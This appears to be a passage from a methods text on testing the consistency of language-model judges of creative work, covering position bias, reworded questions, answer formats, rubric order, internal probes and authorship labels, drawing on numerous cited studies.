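Position bias also affects models that judge pictures. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, Huang, Song and Chen (2026) tested models that judge image edits. Each judge saw an original image, an instruction such as "remove the car", and two edited versions, and picked the better one or called a tie. They then asked each question twice more, once with the edits in reverse order and once with nothing changed. They set the temperature to 0 wherever the service allowed it.

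Qwen3.5-Plus reversed 60.9% of its verdicts when the two edits swapped places and 10.5% when the same comparison was repeated unchanged. Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model tested separately as a replication, reversed 45.5% after the swap and 1.2% on a repeat. Both models were usually consistent when nothing changed but often picked an edit because of its position.

The other judges were more consistent. After the two works were swapped, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same verdict in 90% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 85% and Kimi K2.5 in 80%. VIEScore, an image-scoring method run here on GPT-4o, did so in 69%.

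The judges least affected by order were not always the least affected by other irrelevant changes. Huang and colleagues also measured how much the judges' scores moved after small changes that didn't alter the edit, such as a sticker in a corner of the picture. Of the five main judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash was the steadiest after a swap but had the least steady scores in this test, while Kimi K2.5 had the steadiest scores but was only third steadiest after a swap.

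### How widely models differ

Zhang and colleagues had three models compare 1,000 pairs of summaries in both orders at temperature 0. They told the models to answer with a single letter and no reasons, and allowed ties. Reversing the order changed the verdict on 142 to 908 of the pairs, depending on the model.

| Judge | Verdict depended on order | Picked the second both times | Picked the first both times |
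|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 68 | 38 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 273 | 27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 794 | 1 |

(In the remaining cases, the two verdicts differed in some other way, such as a tie in one order only.)

When DeepSeek changed its choice after the order was reversed, it sometimes picked the first summary both times and sometimes the second, as it would if it were mostly undecided between similar summaries. When Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its choice, it nearly always picked whichever summary came second. Zhang and colleagues' estimates of position bias imply that coming second multiplied a summary's odds of being picked by about 1.2 for DeepSeek, 3 for GPT-4o-mini and 110 for Haiku. With a factor of 110, a judge that would otherwise favor the first summary by 50 to 1 would still usually pick the second.

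Yet Haiku 4.5 changed almost none of its verdicts in one of Ayyagari's repeat tests, although the texts and prompts there were different.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, found a similar spread among older and smaller models. On 1,120 pairs of chatbot answers, a swap changed the verdict 25.3% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. (Their test suite is called SAGE, but it has nothing to do with the method of the same name for scoring literary quality.)

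Feng and colleagues then tested 13 models on a larger set of 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy version, the answers came from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, all six came from the same model and were therefore much closer in quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent judge, gave conflicting verdicts on 7.2% of easy pairs and 25.0% of hard ones. GPT-5-Chat's figures were 14.3% and 43.6%, and Llama 3.1 8B's were 22.1% and 57.3%. They ran the models at their default temperatures and did not report results from repeating each comparison in the same order, so these rates combine position bias with run-to-run variation.

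The jump between the two versions suggests that order matters most when the works are close in quality, so a reversal rate depends on the works as well as the judge, as do the other measures of consistency. Rates from different tests are also hard to compare because the tests differ in whether they allow ties, whether they have the judge give reasons, and whether they count a change from a win to a tie as a reversal.

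The direction of the bias also varies between models. Nemotron favoured the first text and Haiku 4.5 the second, so a tester can't correct for the bias without measuring it in the specific model used as the judge.

### Keeping only the verdicts that survive

A common remedy is to ask in both orders and accept a winner only if the two verdicts agree. The chatbot benchmark MT-Bench uses this rule. Huang and colleagues applied it to their image judges and compared the results with human preferences. The last column of the table below, calculated from their figures, shows the share of rejected verdicts that had matched the human preference before the swap.

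| Judge | Pairs with a winner, one order | Match with people | Pairs with a winner, both orders | Match with people | Match among discarded verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 85% | 81% | 89% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | 89% | 77% | 91% | 56% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 98% | 88% | 79% | 93% | 66% |
| VIEScore | 94% | 73% | 64% | 83% | 52% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98% | 50% | 31% | 37% | 56% |

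Four of the five judges matched people more often under the rule. The rule didn't change any winners, but it removed pairs on which most of the judges had done little better than guessing. That is useful to a developer who has thousands of pairs and can do without a fifth of them. But a user who wants to know which of two stories is better gets no answer if the rule drops that pair, and it is especially likely to drop close pairs.

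A verdict can stay the same when the order of the two works is reversed and still be poor. Discarding the verdicts that changed removed two-thirds of Qwen3.5-Plus's verdicts, and the rest matched human preferences only 37% of the time.

Two matching verdicts are still weak evidence when each order is sampled only once. Keeping only matching verdicts also exaggerates real preferences. In the lighthouse example, both verdicts favour the lighthouse story 45% of the time and the other story 5% of the time. The lighthouse story therefore wins 90% of the matching pairs, although the model picks it only 70% of the time across the two orders.

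A softer version of the rule counts a work as the winner if the model picks it in one order and declares a tie in the other. This recovers some pairs but still leaves out every pair for which the model picks different winners in the two orders.

Averaging a story's win rate over both orders keeps all the data. A story that wins every time when it comes first and never when it comes second averages 50%, so the model has shown no preference between the two stories. If the rates are 90% and 50%, the tester can report a moderate preference of 70%, with position shifting the rate by 20 points either way. These figures show readers how close the call was and how much position contributed, but not which story is better.

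Zhang and colleagues also use many pairs to estimate a judge's position bias and correct for it. They tested this on simulated judges whose biases they had set. The estimates were accurate when the judges saw each pair in both orders, but remained far off when they saw it in only one. The correction assumes that a judge's bias is the same for every pair, so it is less reliable for a single comparison than for a large batch.

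### Ranking several works

Anyone who ranks more than two works by comparing them in pairs should run every pair in both orders. In one pairwise tournament, Gondara and colleagues always put the answer that came earlier in the list first in the prompt. List order was almost unrelated to quality, so with four answers, each position should have won about 25% of the time. Instead, Nemotron chose the first answer on the list 67.5% of the time, and DeepSeek chose the last 44.6% of the time.

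Comparing three or more works allows a second test, which checks for preference cycles. A model might prefer story A to story B, B to C, and C to A, and no ranking of the three stories fits all of these preferences. Swapping the order within each pair cannot detect a cycle, because each preference may stay the same in both orders.

Cycles matter because the winner then depends on the order of the comparisons. Suppose a tester compares two of the stories and then compares the winner with the third. The story left out of the first comparison wins. If the tester starts with A and B, A wins and then loses to C, but if the tester starts with B and C, B wins and then loses to A.

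Random variation can produce cycles, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Three stories make three pairs, and the three forced choices have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, so a judge that picks at random produces a cycle 25% of the time. Even a model that prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, each 70% of the time, produces a cycle in 21% of trials if the tester takes one sample per pair (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7). The tester should therefore first estimate which story in each pair the model prefers on average, over repeated samples in both orders, and then look for cycles among those preferences.

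Feng and colleagues count how many of a judge's verdicts would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. Each question has 30 verdicts because the judge compares 15 pairs in both orders. On the hard version, the count was 4.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 6.7 for GPT-5-Chat and 8.9 for Llama 3.1 8B.

Most of these changes are needed because the models contradict themselves when the order of two works is reversed. When the two verdicts on a pair contradict each other, at least one has to change, whatever the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted itself on 25% of the 15 pairs, which accounts for about 3.75 of its 4.1 changes. The same calculation leaves less than one extra change per question for each of the 13 models. The measure therefore mostly repeats the result of the order swap and provides little evidence of cycles.

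*Incoherent Values?* looks for cycles in a different way. It studies what models value in the world, not how they judge art, but its method would also work for art. The researchers took 100 outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. For example, one set runs from ten minutes of faint contentment to ten minutes of the most intense happiness a person has ever felt. When the models compared two versions of the same outcome, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time.

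The researchers then compared each rung with a fixed alternative, such as saving one alligator from death. If a model's choices consistently favor more happiness over less, it should pick the happiness at least as often at each higher rung. The models met this standard 59.5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.1% and 76.0% in two configurations, while GPT-5.4 scored 58.6% and 41.3%.

That standard is stricter than requiring no cycles. A model that picks mild happiness over the alligator 90% of the time and stronger happiness only 80% of the time fails it, but the model still prefers both to the alligator, so there is no cycle. A cycle appears only if the share drops from above 50% to below it. Chance may explain some of the failures. The alligator example used 20 trials per rung, which gives a standard error of about 11 points for a share near 50%, so a small drop from one rung to the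 next could easily be noise.

To try this with fiction, a tester could make a worse copy of the lighthouse story, perhaps by cutting its ending, and check that the model prefers the original. The tester would then have the model compare each version with a rival story, in both orders. If the worse copy beats the rival but the original loses to it, the model's preferences form a cycle.

A model's preferences can form a cycle even when its opinions are stable. Suppose a judge compares stories on plot, dialogue and ending, and prefers whichever wins on two of the three. It ranks the stories A, B, C for plot, B, C, A for dialogue and C, A, B for ending. A then beats B on plot and ending, B beats C on plot and dialogue, and C beats A on dialogue and ending. The cycle arises because the judge counts how many criteria each story wins on without considering how much better it is on each.

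Feng and colleagues suspect a less orderly cause in the models they tested, which may apply different criteria to different pairs. A model might favor originality in one comparison and polish in the next. A tester who finds a cycle can check the model's stated reasons for signs of this, although those reasons may not reflect what produced the verdict.

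## Rewording the question and changing the form of the answer

A model that picks the lighthouse story whichever story comes first has still answered only one version of the question. Other users might ask which story is stronger, which is worse, or what score out of ten each deserves. If the model prefers the lighthouse story under only one of these phrasings, its preference depends on the phrasing as well as the story.

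### Writing variants that mean the same

Before writing any variants, the tester should write down the quality to judge, the intended reader, and the answers the model may give. "Which of these two stories is better?" and "Of the two stories below, which is the stronger?" match on all three. "Which is better written?" narrows the question to the prose, and "Which would you recommend?" makes the answer depend partly on the reader's tastes. Such changes can matter a great deal. For example, the judge that usually called a scrambled story more creative than the original did not call it better.

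Each variant should also give the model the same information. Leaving some out tests something different, as when TASTE hid the question that the research proposals were answering.

Models can draft paraphrases quickly, but people need to check them. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, had GPT-4 write questions on topics such as euthanasia, along with several paraphrases of each. They read all the English paraphrases and removed 3 of 657 on controversial topics and none of 396 on uncontroversial ones. In one rejected pair, the first question asked whether the government should provide a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants, and the second asked whether doing so was the government's responsibility. Someone could sensibly answer yes to the first and no to the second, so they are not paraphrases, and a tester can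 check any pair of wordings in the same way.

It also helps to ask people who did not write the variants whether all the wordings mean the same thing. The tester should slip in a few that differ in meaning, because raters who approve every variant may not be reading closely.

The tester should reword the question but leave the work unchanged. A story's wording is part of what the model is judging, so paraphrasing the story changes the work. An argument, however, can be reworded without becoming a different argument, and Oesterheld, who studies whether consistency can measure a model's competence at philosophy, tested models on critiques with slightly altered wording.

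### Measuring the gap between two wordings

Suppose a model scores a story on a scale from 0 to 1, answering 20 times under each of two wordings of the question, and the averages are 0.70 and 0.60. Some of that difference is probably due to chance, as with an order swap.

The size of this chance contribution is predictable. The variance of a set of scores is their average squared distance from the mean. Averaging n scores divides the variance by n, and the variances of two independent averages add up when one is subtracted from the other. The squared difference between the two sample means is therefore too large, on average, by the sum of the two variances divided by n. Oesterheld subtracts this amount:

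squared gap = (mean 1 − mean 2)² − (variance 1 + variance 2) ÷ n

If the scores have a variance of 0.04 under each wording, the estimate of the squared gap is 0.10² − (0.04 + 0.04) ÷ 20 = 0.010 − 0.004 = 0.006. The square root gives a gap of about 0.08, compared with 0.10 before the correction.

The uncorrected figure exaggerates instability because it counts run-to-run variation as an effect of wording. Even if the change in wording had no effect, the uncorrected squared gap would average 0.004 with 20 samples per wording, equivalent to a gap of about 0.06. With five samples per wording, it would average 0.016, equivalent to a gap of about 0.13. A tester who took fewer samples would therefore conclude that the same model was less stable.

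The corrected estimate can be negative, even though a real squared gap cannot. With averages of 0.63 and 0.60, it would be 0.0009 − 0.004, or about −0.003. A negative result means the difference is smaller than chance alone would usually produce. When averaging over many stories, the tester should keep the negative values and take the square root only at the end, because replacing them with zeros would bring back the exaggeration.

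For a single story, the estimate is imprecise. In the example, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.06 (the square root of 0.004), so a difference of 0.10 could easily arise by chance. With 100 samples per wording, the standard error would be about 0.03, and the same difference would be convincing.

Choices need more samples than scores like these. If the model picks the lighthouse story 70% of the time under one wording and 60% under the other, the variances are 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. With 20 samples per wording, the correction is (0.21 + 0.24) / 20, or about 0.02, which is twice the squared difference of 0.01. A ten-point difference reaches twice its standard error only at about 180 samples per wording. A tester who only wants to know which story the model tends to pick needs far fewer. For example, 20 samples can cover five wordings and both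 orders of the stories, with two samples for each combination.

A judge that gives every story 0.7 has no gap between wordings, but it doesn't distinguish between the stories. Oesterheld therefore divides the squared gap by the variance of the judge's scores across all the works. If that variance is 0.03, the example gives 0.006 ÷ 0.03, or 0.2. Krippendorff's alpha uses the same idea. The ratio can make a judge that gives many 0s and 1s look more consistent than it is, because extreme scores raise the variance.

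### How much paraphrases matter

In early work, Moore and colleagues tested models such as Llama 3 and GPT-4o on more than 300 topics and found that the large models were about as consistent across paraphrases as the people they surveyed. They measured consistency from the probabilities of the answer letters, so sampling noise did not inflate the differences. The chat models were more consistent on uncontroversial topics, such as national parks, than on controversial ones.

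These were questions about values, and most of them had yes-or-no answers. A model's training data probably includes many arguments about euthanasia, but it includes none about a story that somebody wrote last week, so the model's verdict on the story may depend more on how the user asks.

There is some evidence that rewording the question changes the scores models give short literary texts. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026, in *CLIN*) had models score 200 Persian texts, many of them a single sentence long, from 1 to 3, then paraphrased the scoring questions and checked how closely the new scores followed the old ones. The correlation was 0.64 for originality, scored by DeepSeek-V3, but only 0.33 for fluency (here, the variety of ideas) and 0.36 for elaboration, both scored by Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

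Some of that disagreement must be run-to-run variation, and a three-step scale produces many ties. But when Modarres and colleagues had the model answer the questions together instead of one at a time, the correlations with the original scores were 0.67, 0.60 and 0.54. Chance variation and ties affect both comparisons, so they don't easily explain why paraphrasing changed the fluency and elaboration scores so much more than asking the questions together did. More likely, the new wording changed how Claude understood those two criteria. "Fluency" is an odd name for variety of ideas, so the exact definition in the prompt may have had a lot of influence.

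### Opposite questions

A tester can also ask which story is worse. If the model has to choose one of the two, the tester can count it as preferring the lighthouse story when it picks the other one, and can put the answers to both questions on the same scale.

Suppose the model picks the lighthouse story 80% of the time when asked which story is better and 40% of the time when asked which is worse. When asked which is worse, it picks the other story 60% of the time, so it prefers the lighthouse story 60% of the time under that wording. Its lean toward the lighthouse story is the average of 80% and 60%, which is 70%. Each figure is 10 points from that average because the model also tends to name the lighthouse story whichever question it is asked.

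That tendency could come from the story, perhaps because it is more memorable, or from its position in the prompt. A model that favours the first text may pick it as both the better and the worse of the two. To separate these explanations, the tester should ask both questions with the texts in each order. Five samples of each of the four combinations make 20 in all.

Yes-or-no questions have a similar problem, because a model may be inclined to say yes. If it says yes 60% of the time to "Is this plot original?" and 60% of the time to "Is this plot unoriginal?", its answers favour neither view, and either question alone would have given the wrong impression. Two answers of no are not necessarily a contradiction, though, because a middling plot might be neither original nor unoriginal.

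Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* with solutions to practical problems, some of which used everyday objects in unusual ways. They asked a model whether each solution was conventional, then whether it was unconventional. About 20% of the evaluations contradicted each other.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to the wording. When Lu and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet assess 20 of the problem-solving cases three times each, only 40% of the cases got consistent judgments. If each judgment had two possible values, two of the three pairs of runs disagreed in each inconsistent case, so two runs disagreed on about 40% of all cases on average. That is more than the 20% for opposite questions. The comparison is rough, with only 20 cases, but repetition alone might account for all the contradictions. The model's overall preference also changed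 with the question, which is better evidence for an effect of wording, because random changes would mostly have cancelled out across hundreds of solutions.

A comment posted with Oesterheld's write-up describes a similar test, in which models judged which of two things had more of some quality and then which had less. The commenter reports, without giving figures, that consistency between the two answers was surprisingly low but higher in more capable models.

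### Scores, choices and free text

Scores, choices and free text allow different answers, so a tester has to work out which differences between them are real disagreements. A model doesn't contradict itself if it gives two stories 8 out of 10 and then picks one when it has to choose. Either the score was too coarse to show a small preference, or the model had no preference and picked one only because it had to.

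Gondara and colleagues had three judges rate the same 15,406 chatbot answers in several formats to measure how finely each format distinguishes between answers. The number of levels in the table is one divided by the chance that two random answers get the same score. If that chance is one in seven, the format distinguishes answers about as well as a scale with seven equally used levels. The last column gives the share of requests on which the judge's top answer was also one that GPT-4 had rated highest. Picking at random would give 36%.

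| Format | Levels in practice | Requests with a tie for first place | Top answer matched GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | about 2 | 77–78% | 48–51% |
| 1 to 5 | 3.3–4.2 | 60–66% | 48–58% |
| 0 to 100 | 7.0–9.9 | 40–47% | 54–62% |

The 0–100 scale has 101 possible scores, but the judges used it like a scale with 7 to 10 levels, or up to 12 by another measure. Between 75% and almost 100% of their scores were multiples of five, so a score of 85 doesn't imply that the judge considered 84 and 86.

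Coarse scales can make a judge look steadier than it is. A judge that gives a story 78 in one run and 83 in the next would probably accept it both times if it could only answer "accept" or "reject", so the format would hide the change. Testers therefore shouldn't compare percentage agreement across formats without correcting for chance, and even then the finer scale may show differences that the coarser one cannot.

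Each judge in this experiment gave one answer at temperature 0. Gondara and colleagues point out that repeated sampling would recover some of the lost detail. If a judge accepts one story in 95% of runs and another in 70%, those rates distinguish two stories that would probably tie in a single run.

A model answering in free text can say more, but it can also avoid choosing. One experimenter asked GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 which of two tasks they would rather do. The 12 tasks ranged from writing a short poem to designing a lethal virus, and included doing nothing. Each model answered once in free text, which a second model read to find the choice, and once in a structured format that required it to name one of the two tasks. The experimenter then converted the choices into a rating for each task, with doing nothing fixed at zero.

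The two formats agreed on which tasks the models ranked above doing nothing and which they ranked below it, but often disagreed on how far above or below. This was partly because both models frequently refused to choose between two harmful tasks in free text, which left few comparisons for rating those tasks. But some ratings differed by more than their margins of error, and the free-text version also let the models reason before choosing. The test covered only 12 tasks and measured preferences between them, not judgments of artworks. Still, the result suggests that a strong preference can keep its direction when the format changes, even if its strength changes.

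Moore and colleagues likewise found most models somewhat less consistent in open-ended answers than in multiple choice. They used Llama 3 to label which side each open-ended answer took, so some of the extra inconsistency may have come from the labeling rather than the answers themselves. A tester who uses a model this way should read a sample of the answers by hand.

To compare answer formats fairly on a pair of stories, the tester should offer the same options in each. If the model can write that the stories are about equally good, the multiple-choice version needs an option for a tie. The tester can then convert scores to choices by recording which story scored higher, and check whether the same story wins in each format. It is reasonable to require the formats to agree on the winner but not on the exact margin, because a two-point lead on a 0–100 scale doesn't correspond to a fixed share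 of wins.

### Reordering a rubric

Testers often give a judge a rubric, which is a list of criteria or a description of what each score means. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) studied whether the order in which a rubric lists the scores matters. A rubric for scores from 1 to 5 works like a multiple-choice question with five options, so a judge might favour a score because of its position in the list.

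To test this, they rotated the list through ten orders, in which each score appeared twice in each of the five places. A judge that ignores the order would then choose each place 20% of the time, however good the texts are. When scoring 96 stories written by people, Gemma-3-27B chose the top option 14% of the time and the bottom one 29%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the top option more often than the bottom one, 26% of the time compared with 19%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B was close to even.

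The order of the criteria also affects the scores when a judge rates several at once. Xu and colleagues had six open models score the stories for coherence, empathy, surprise, engagement, relevance and complexity, and changed only the order of the criteria. Moving a criterion from its worst to its best place in the list raised its average score by 0.25 to 0.45 points out of 5, depending on the judge. In a similar test on summaries, the largest difference was 0.80 points. A judge writes its scores one after another, so earlier scores may influence later ones.

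Shifts of this size can change which work ranks first. For sets of four chatbot answers or summaries, Xu and colleagues compared rankings based on the usual order of the score descriptions with rankings averaged over ten orders. The winner changed in 15% to 41% of cases. Some of these changes probably only broke ties. At temperature 0, repeating the usual order gives nearly the same whole-number score each time, so two answers can easily tie for first, and averaging over different orders separates them. This would explain why the winner often changed even for GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no overall preference for any place in the list.

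Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect on the bias. Adding two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, cut it by about a third. The most useful remedy was averaging over several orders, and random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. Averaging over three orders achieved 70% of the improvement in agreement with human ratings that ten orders did, while repeating a single order ten times achieved only 8%. The improvement was clearest for judges with a strong bias. None of the six judges was a leading commercial model, so anyone using one of those would need to measure the effect rather than assume these figures apply.

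### Looking inside the model

A model whose answers change with the wording of a question might still have a steady judgment that the wording distorts when the model answers. Researchers can look for such a judgment by examining the numbers the model computes internally before it answers. *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?* (Ryu and Yanaka, 2026) examines these numbers in models that take images as well as text.

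The researchers used a method called linear probing. They showed a model many photographs that people had rated for qualities such as lighting and colour harmony, and recorded the model's internal numbers for each one. They then fitted a formula, called a probe, that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to predict the human rating for one quality. If the probe also predicts ratings well for photographs not used to fit it, the internal numbers contain information about that quality.

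For the smallest model, Qwen3-VL 2B, they repeated the procedure with four different instructions. The table shows how well the predictions correlated with the human ratings for three of the twelve qualities.

| Instruction | Overall quality | Colour harmony | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the aesthetics of the image | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Give only a score from 1 to 5 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
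| Assess it with a list of qualities in mind | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Describe today's weather in one sentence | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.63 |

The instruction made almost no difference, even when it was unrelated to the picture's quality. So rewording the question does not seem to stop the model from taking in the information needed to judge a photograph. If its verdicts vary with the wording, the cause is probably how it uses that information.

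The model's written scores also suggest that it uses the information poorly. Ryu and Yanaka asked Qwen3-VL 2B to rate artworks from 1 to 5 and compared its scores with those of 200 individual people. The average correlation was only 0.10. A probe fitted to each person's ratings of 100 other artworks reached 0.57. That probe drew on the person's own taste, but one fitted to general ratings of the same artworks still reached 0.42. For photographs the gap was smaller, with 0.50 for written scores and 0.60 for either kind of probe. The format may explain part of the difference, because a whole number from 1 to 5 loses detail that a probe keeps.

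These results don't show that the model has a steady judgment of its own. The probe learns from human ratings how much weight to give each internal number, so the standard of quality comes from people. Ryu and Yanaka also fitted probes to DINOv3, an image model that has no language and cannot give a verdict. Those probes predicted overall quality with correlations of 0.64 and 0.67, not far below the 0.73 for Qwen3-VL 2B. So a system can contain information that supports a judgment without making one. The researchers also note that a model may not use the information a probe can read.

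The equal correlations are also weaker evidence of consistency than they seem, because the procedure fitted new probes for each instruction. The model could have represented the same photograph quite differently each time. A stronger test would fit a probe to the model's own average verdicts under one wording and check whether it predicts the verdicts under another. The experimenter could then alter the internal numbers that the probe relies on and check whether the verdict changes as predicted. If both worked, that would be good evidence that the different answers come from a shared judgment.

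## Changing what the model is told about the author or the user

People who ask a model to judge a story often mention who wrote it, whether a famous author, a chatbot or the user. If the model's verdict on the same text changes depending on who they say wrote it, that is a framing effect, unless authorship is relevant to the question.

### Why the test needs three conditions

Suppose a tester has one story by a person and one by a model, and wants to know whether a judge is biased against AI writing. The judge may pick the human story more often simply because it is better, so counting its picks won't show bias. Adding true labels and counting again is an improvement, but still doesn't settle the question. If the AI story now loses more often, the label may only have prompted the judge to look for real flaws.

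The judge compares the same human-written story and AI-written story with no labels, with true labels and with reversed labels, each time in a new conversation. If true labels only help the judge notice real flaws in the AI story, that story shouldn't win more often when it is labelled human-written than when it has no label. If it does, the label itself is affecting the verdict.

As with an order swap, the average of the two labelled conditions gives the judge's preference, and half the difference between them gives the label's effect. The condition without labels serves as a check, since its result should be close to that average if the labels have equally strong effects in opposite directions.

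In a pairwise test, one story always has a human label and the other an AI label, so a shift in the judge's choices could reflect a bias toward human authors or a bias against AI. Distinguishing these biases requires a test that scores each work alone.

### Queneau against GPT-4

Haverals and Martin (2026) used this design on people and models in *The Human-Authorship Halo*. Their material came from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which tells one anecdote about a quarrel on a bus in 99 ways. They chose 30 of these in Barbara Wright's English translation, including a Cockney version, a sonnet, a science fiction version and a version without the letter "e". GPT-4 rewrote the plainest version of the anecdote in each of the same styles, following a brief instruction. For each style, the judges picked whichever of the two versions matched it better.

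In the human group, 556 people each compared five pairs in only one condition, so nobody could notice that the labels were swapped. Thirteen models, including GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1, compared all 30 pairs three times in each condition. The labels read "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". The table shows how often each group picked the AI version. Its last row comes from a second, larger study.

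| Judges | No labels | True labels | Reversed labels | Effect of reversing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| 13 models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
| 14 models, second study | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | 25.8 points |

Without labels, the 13 models were evenly split. With true labels, they picked GPT-4's version less than a third of the time, and with reversed labels, nearly two-thirds of the time. Averaged across the two labelled conditions, the models picked it 47% of the time and the people 55%, both close to their unlabelled figures. So the labels shifted choices by about 17 points in either direction for models and 7 for people, but barely changed the underlying preference.

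Every model showed a larger gap than people did, so a few outliers do not explain the models' average. On Cohen's h, a standard measure of the difference between two percentages, the gap was 0.28 for people and ranged from 0.40 for Llama 4 Maverick to 1.50 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The models might have been responding to prestige in the labels, since Queneau is a celebrated author and "written" sounds better than "generated". To test this, Haverals and Martin tried "written by an award-winning AI" against "written by a human", and then the plain pair "AI-authored" and "Human-authored". Both versions produced effects of similar size. They also repeated the plain version at temperature 0 and got the same pattern, so the shift doesn't depend on random sampling.

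GPT-4's writing might also have caused the effect, so a second study used texts from 14 models. Each model wrote in all 30 styles, then compared each of the 420 texts with Queneau's version in the same style. The overall effect was smaller, at 25.8 points, but still large. It ranged from 7 points in favour of the AI label to 70 points against it, depending on which model judged and which wrote.

The published figures also allow a rough estimate of how much chance contributed. In 32.5% of 5,846 comparisons, a model made different choices under the true and reversed labels. The 25.8-point effect is the share of comparisons in which the change followed the human label minus the share in which it went against it. The model therefore picked whichever text had the human label in about 29% of comparisons, and whichever had the AI label in about 3%. Random variation would produce both kinds of change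 equally often, so it probably explains no more than about 7 of the 32.5 points.

### The same word as a virtue and a fault

The brief reasons the models gave for their choices also changed with the labels. Queneau's science fiction version is full of invented words such as "vrxtz" and "astrohelicoptering", whereas GPT-4's moves the bus passengers to a space shuttle. Under true labels, Claude Sonnet 4 picked Queneau's version and described the invented words as a sign of real world-building. Under reversed labels, it picked GPT-4's version and described the same words as a distraction from the story.

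The Cockney pair produced one of the largest shifts. Wright respells nearly every word to imitate the accent, while GPT-4 mostly adds slang. In the first study, the models picked GPT-4's version in 9 of 39 comparisons when it was correctly labeled, and in 35 of 39 when it was credited to a human. They treated Wright's spelling as evidence of commitment to the accent when the labels were correct, and as caricature when GPT-4's version was credited to a human.

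The lipogram leaves less room for disagreement than the Cockney version, because GPT-4's text uses the forbidden letter nine times and Queneau's never uses it. Yet models chose GPT-4's text 29% of the time when the labels were true and 64% of the time when they were reversed. GPT-4o Mini even praised it for leaving out the letter. People chose GPT-4's text less often when the labels were reversed, falling from 39% to 18%, but only about 30 people judged this pair in each condition.

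To find out how common such reversals are, Haverals and Martin had three language models sort the reasons from the second study into six kinds of argument and record which text each argument favoured. The three models did not see the labels. The table covers the cases where a judge made the same kind of argument under both labellings.

| Kind of argument | Favoured a different text after the labels changed |
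|---|---|
| Particular words or spellings | 31% |
| Following a formal rule | 30% |
| Fit with the genre | 29% |
| Natural or forced voice | 25% |
| Originality | 13% |
| Clarity | 9% |

Between 85% and 97% of the changes, depending on the kind of argument, favoured the text with the human label. Arguments about clarity changed least, perhaps because Queneau's experiments are harder to follow whoever wrote them, so the judges could rely more on the text itself. The figures for voice and originality are less certain because two people who sorted a sample of 98 cases often disagreed about whether a reason mentioned those qualities, though they nearly always agreed on which text it favoured.

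The models chose first and explained afterwards, so their explanations don't show what caused the choice, though they do match it closely. At least one argument changed sides in 96% of cases where the choice changed, and in only about 1% of cases where it stayed the same. Each explanation is plausible on its own, and a user who reads only one can't tell from it that a different label would have reversed the verdict. To find out, the user would have to change the label and ask again.

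### Labels and newer models

Those two studies used only older models as judges. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. It also scored each work alone, so a bonus can be separated from a penalty.

Because a model might recognise its own prose, the models did not write stories. Each one instead picked 20 ingredients for a story from a list of 200 ready-made sentences describing events, characters, settings and styles. The judges scored these selections from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence and two other qualities. In the labelled test, the prompt described a selection either as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model", and each label was false half the time.

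Scores averaged 0.43 points higher when selections were labelled "your own" than when they were labelled "another language model", and which model had actually made the selection had no detectable effect. Six of the ten judges gave higher scores under the first label and lower scores under the second than they gave the same selections without labels. Opus 4.7 raised its scores by 0.28 points for work labelled as its own and barely changed them for work labelled as another model's. GPT-5.5 lowered its scores by 0.34 points for work labelled as another model's and didn't raise them for work labelled as its own.

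A simple prejudice against machines doesn't explain why a model gives work a higher score when told it is "your own", since the model is a machine too. The label also doesn't always raise every score. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with full research proposals, scored from 1 to 10, the "your own" label raised scores for novelty by 0.24 points but lowered those for feasibility by 0.12.

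Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, tested a much less conspicuous label by changing only the filename, using names such as "Document_from_Claude.md" and "Document_from_Sergey.md". Popov had written the four documents himself: part of a popular book, an article about junior chess, a teaching assignment and a model exam answer. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each scored the writing from 0 to 10, with 152 runs for every combination of document and filename.

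On average, the filename hardly affected scores. Crediting a language model lowered GPT's and Gemini's scores and raised Claude's, in each case by 0.1 to 0.2 points. But scores for individual documents shifted much more. Claude's average score for the book excerpt varied by 0.85 points between filenames, a large shift given that its highest- and lowest-scoring documents were only 1.9 points apart. Crediting Claude instead of a rival model raised Claude's score for the exam answer by 0.75 points and lowered its score for the book excerpt by 0.56. Gemini scored the exam answer 0.24 points higher when it came "from Chen" than when it came "from Sergey", but scored the book excerpt 0.35 points lower.

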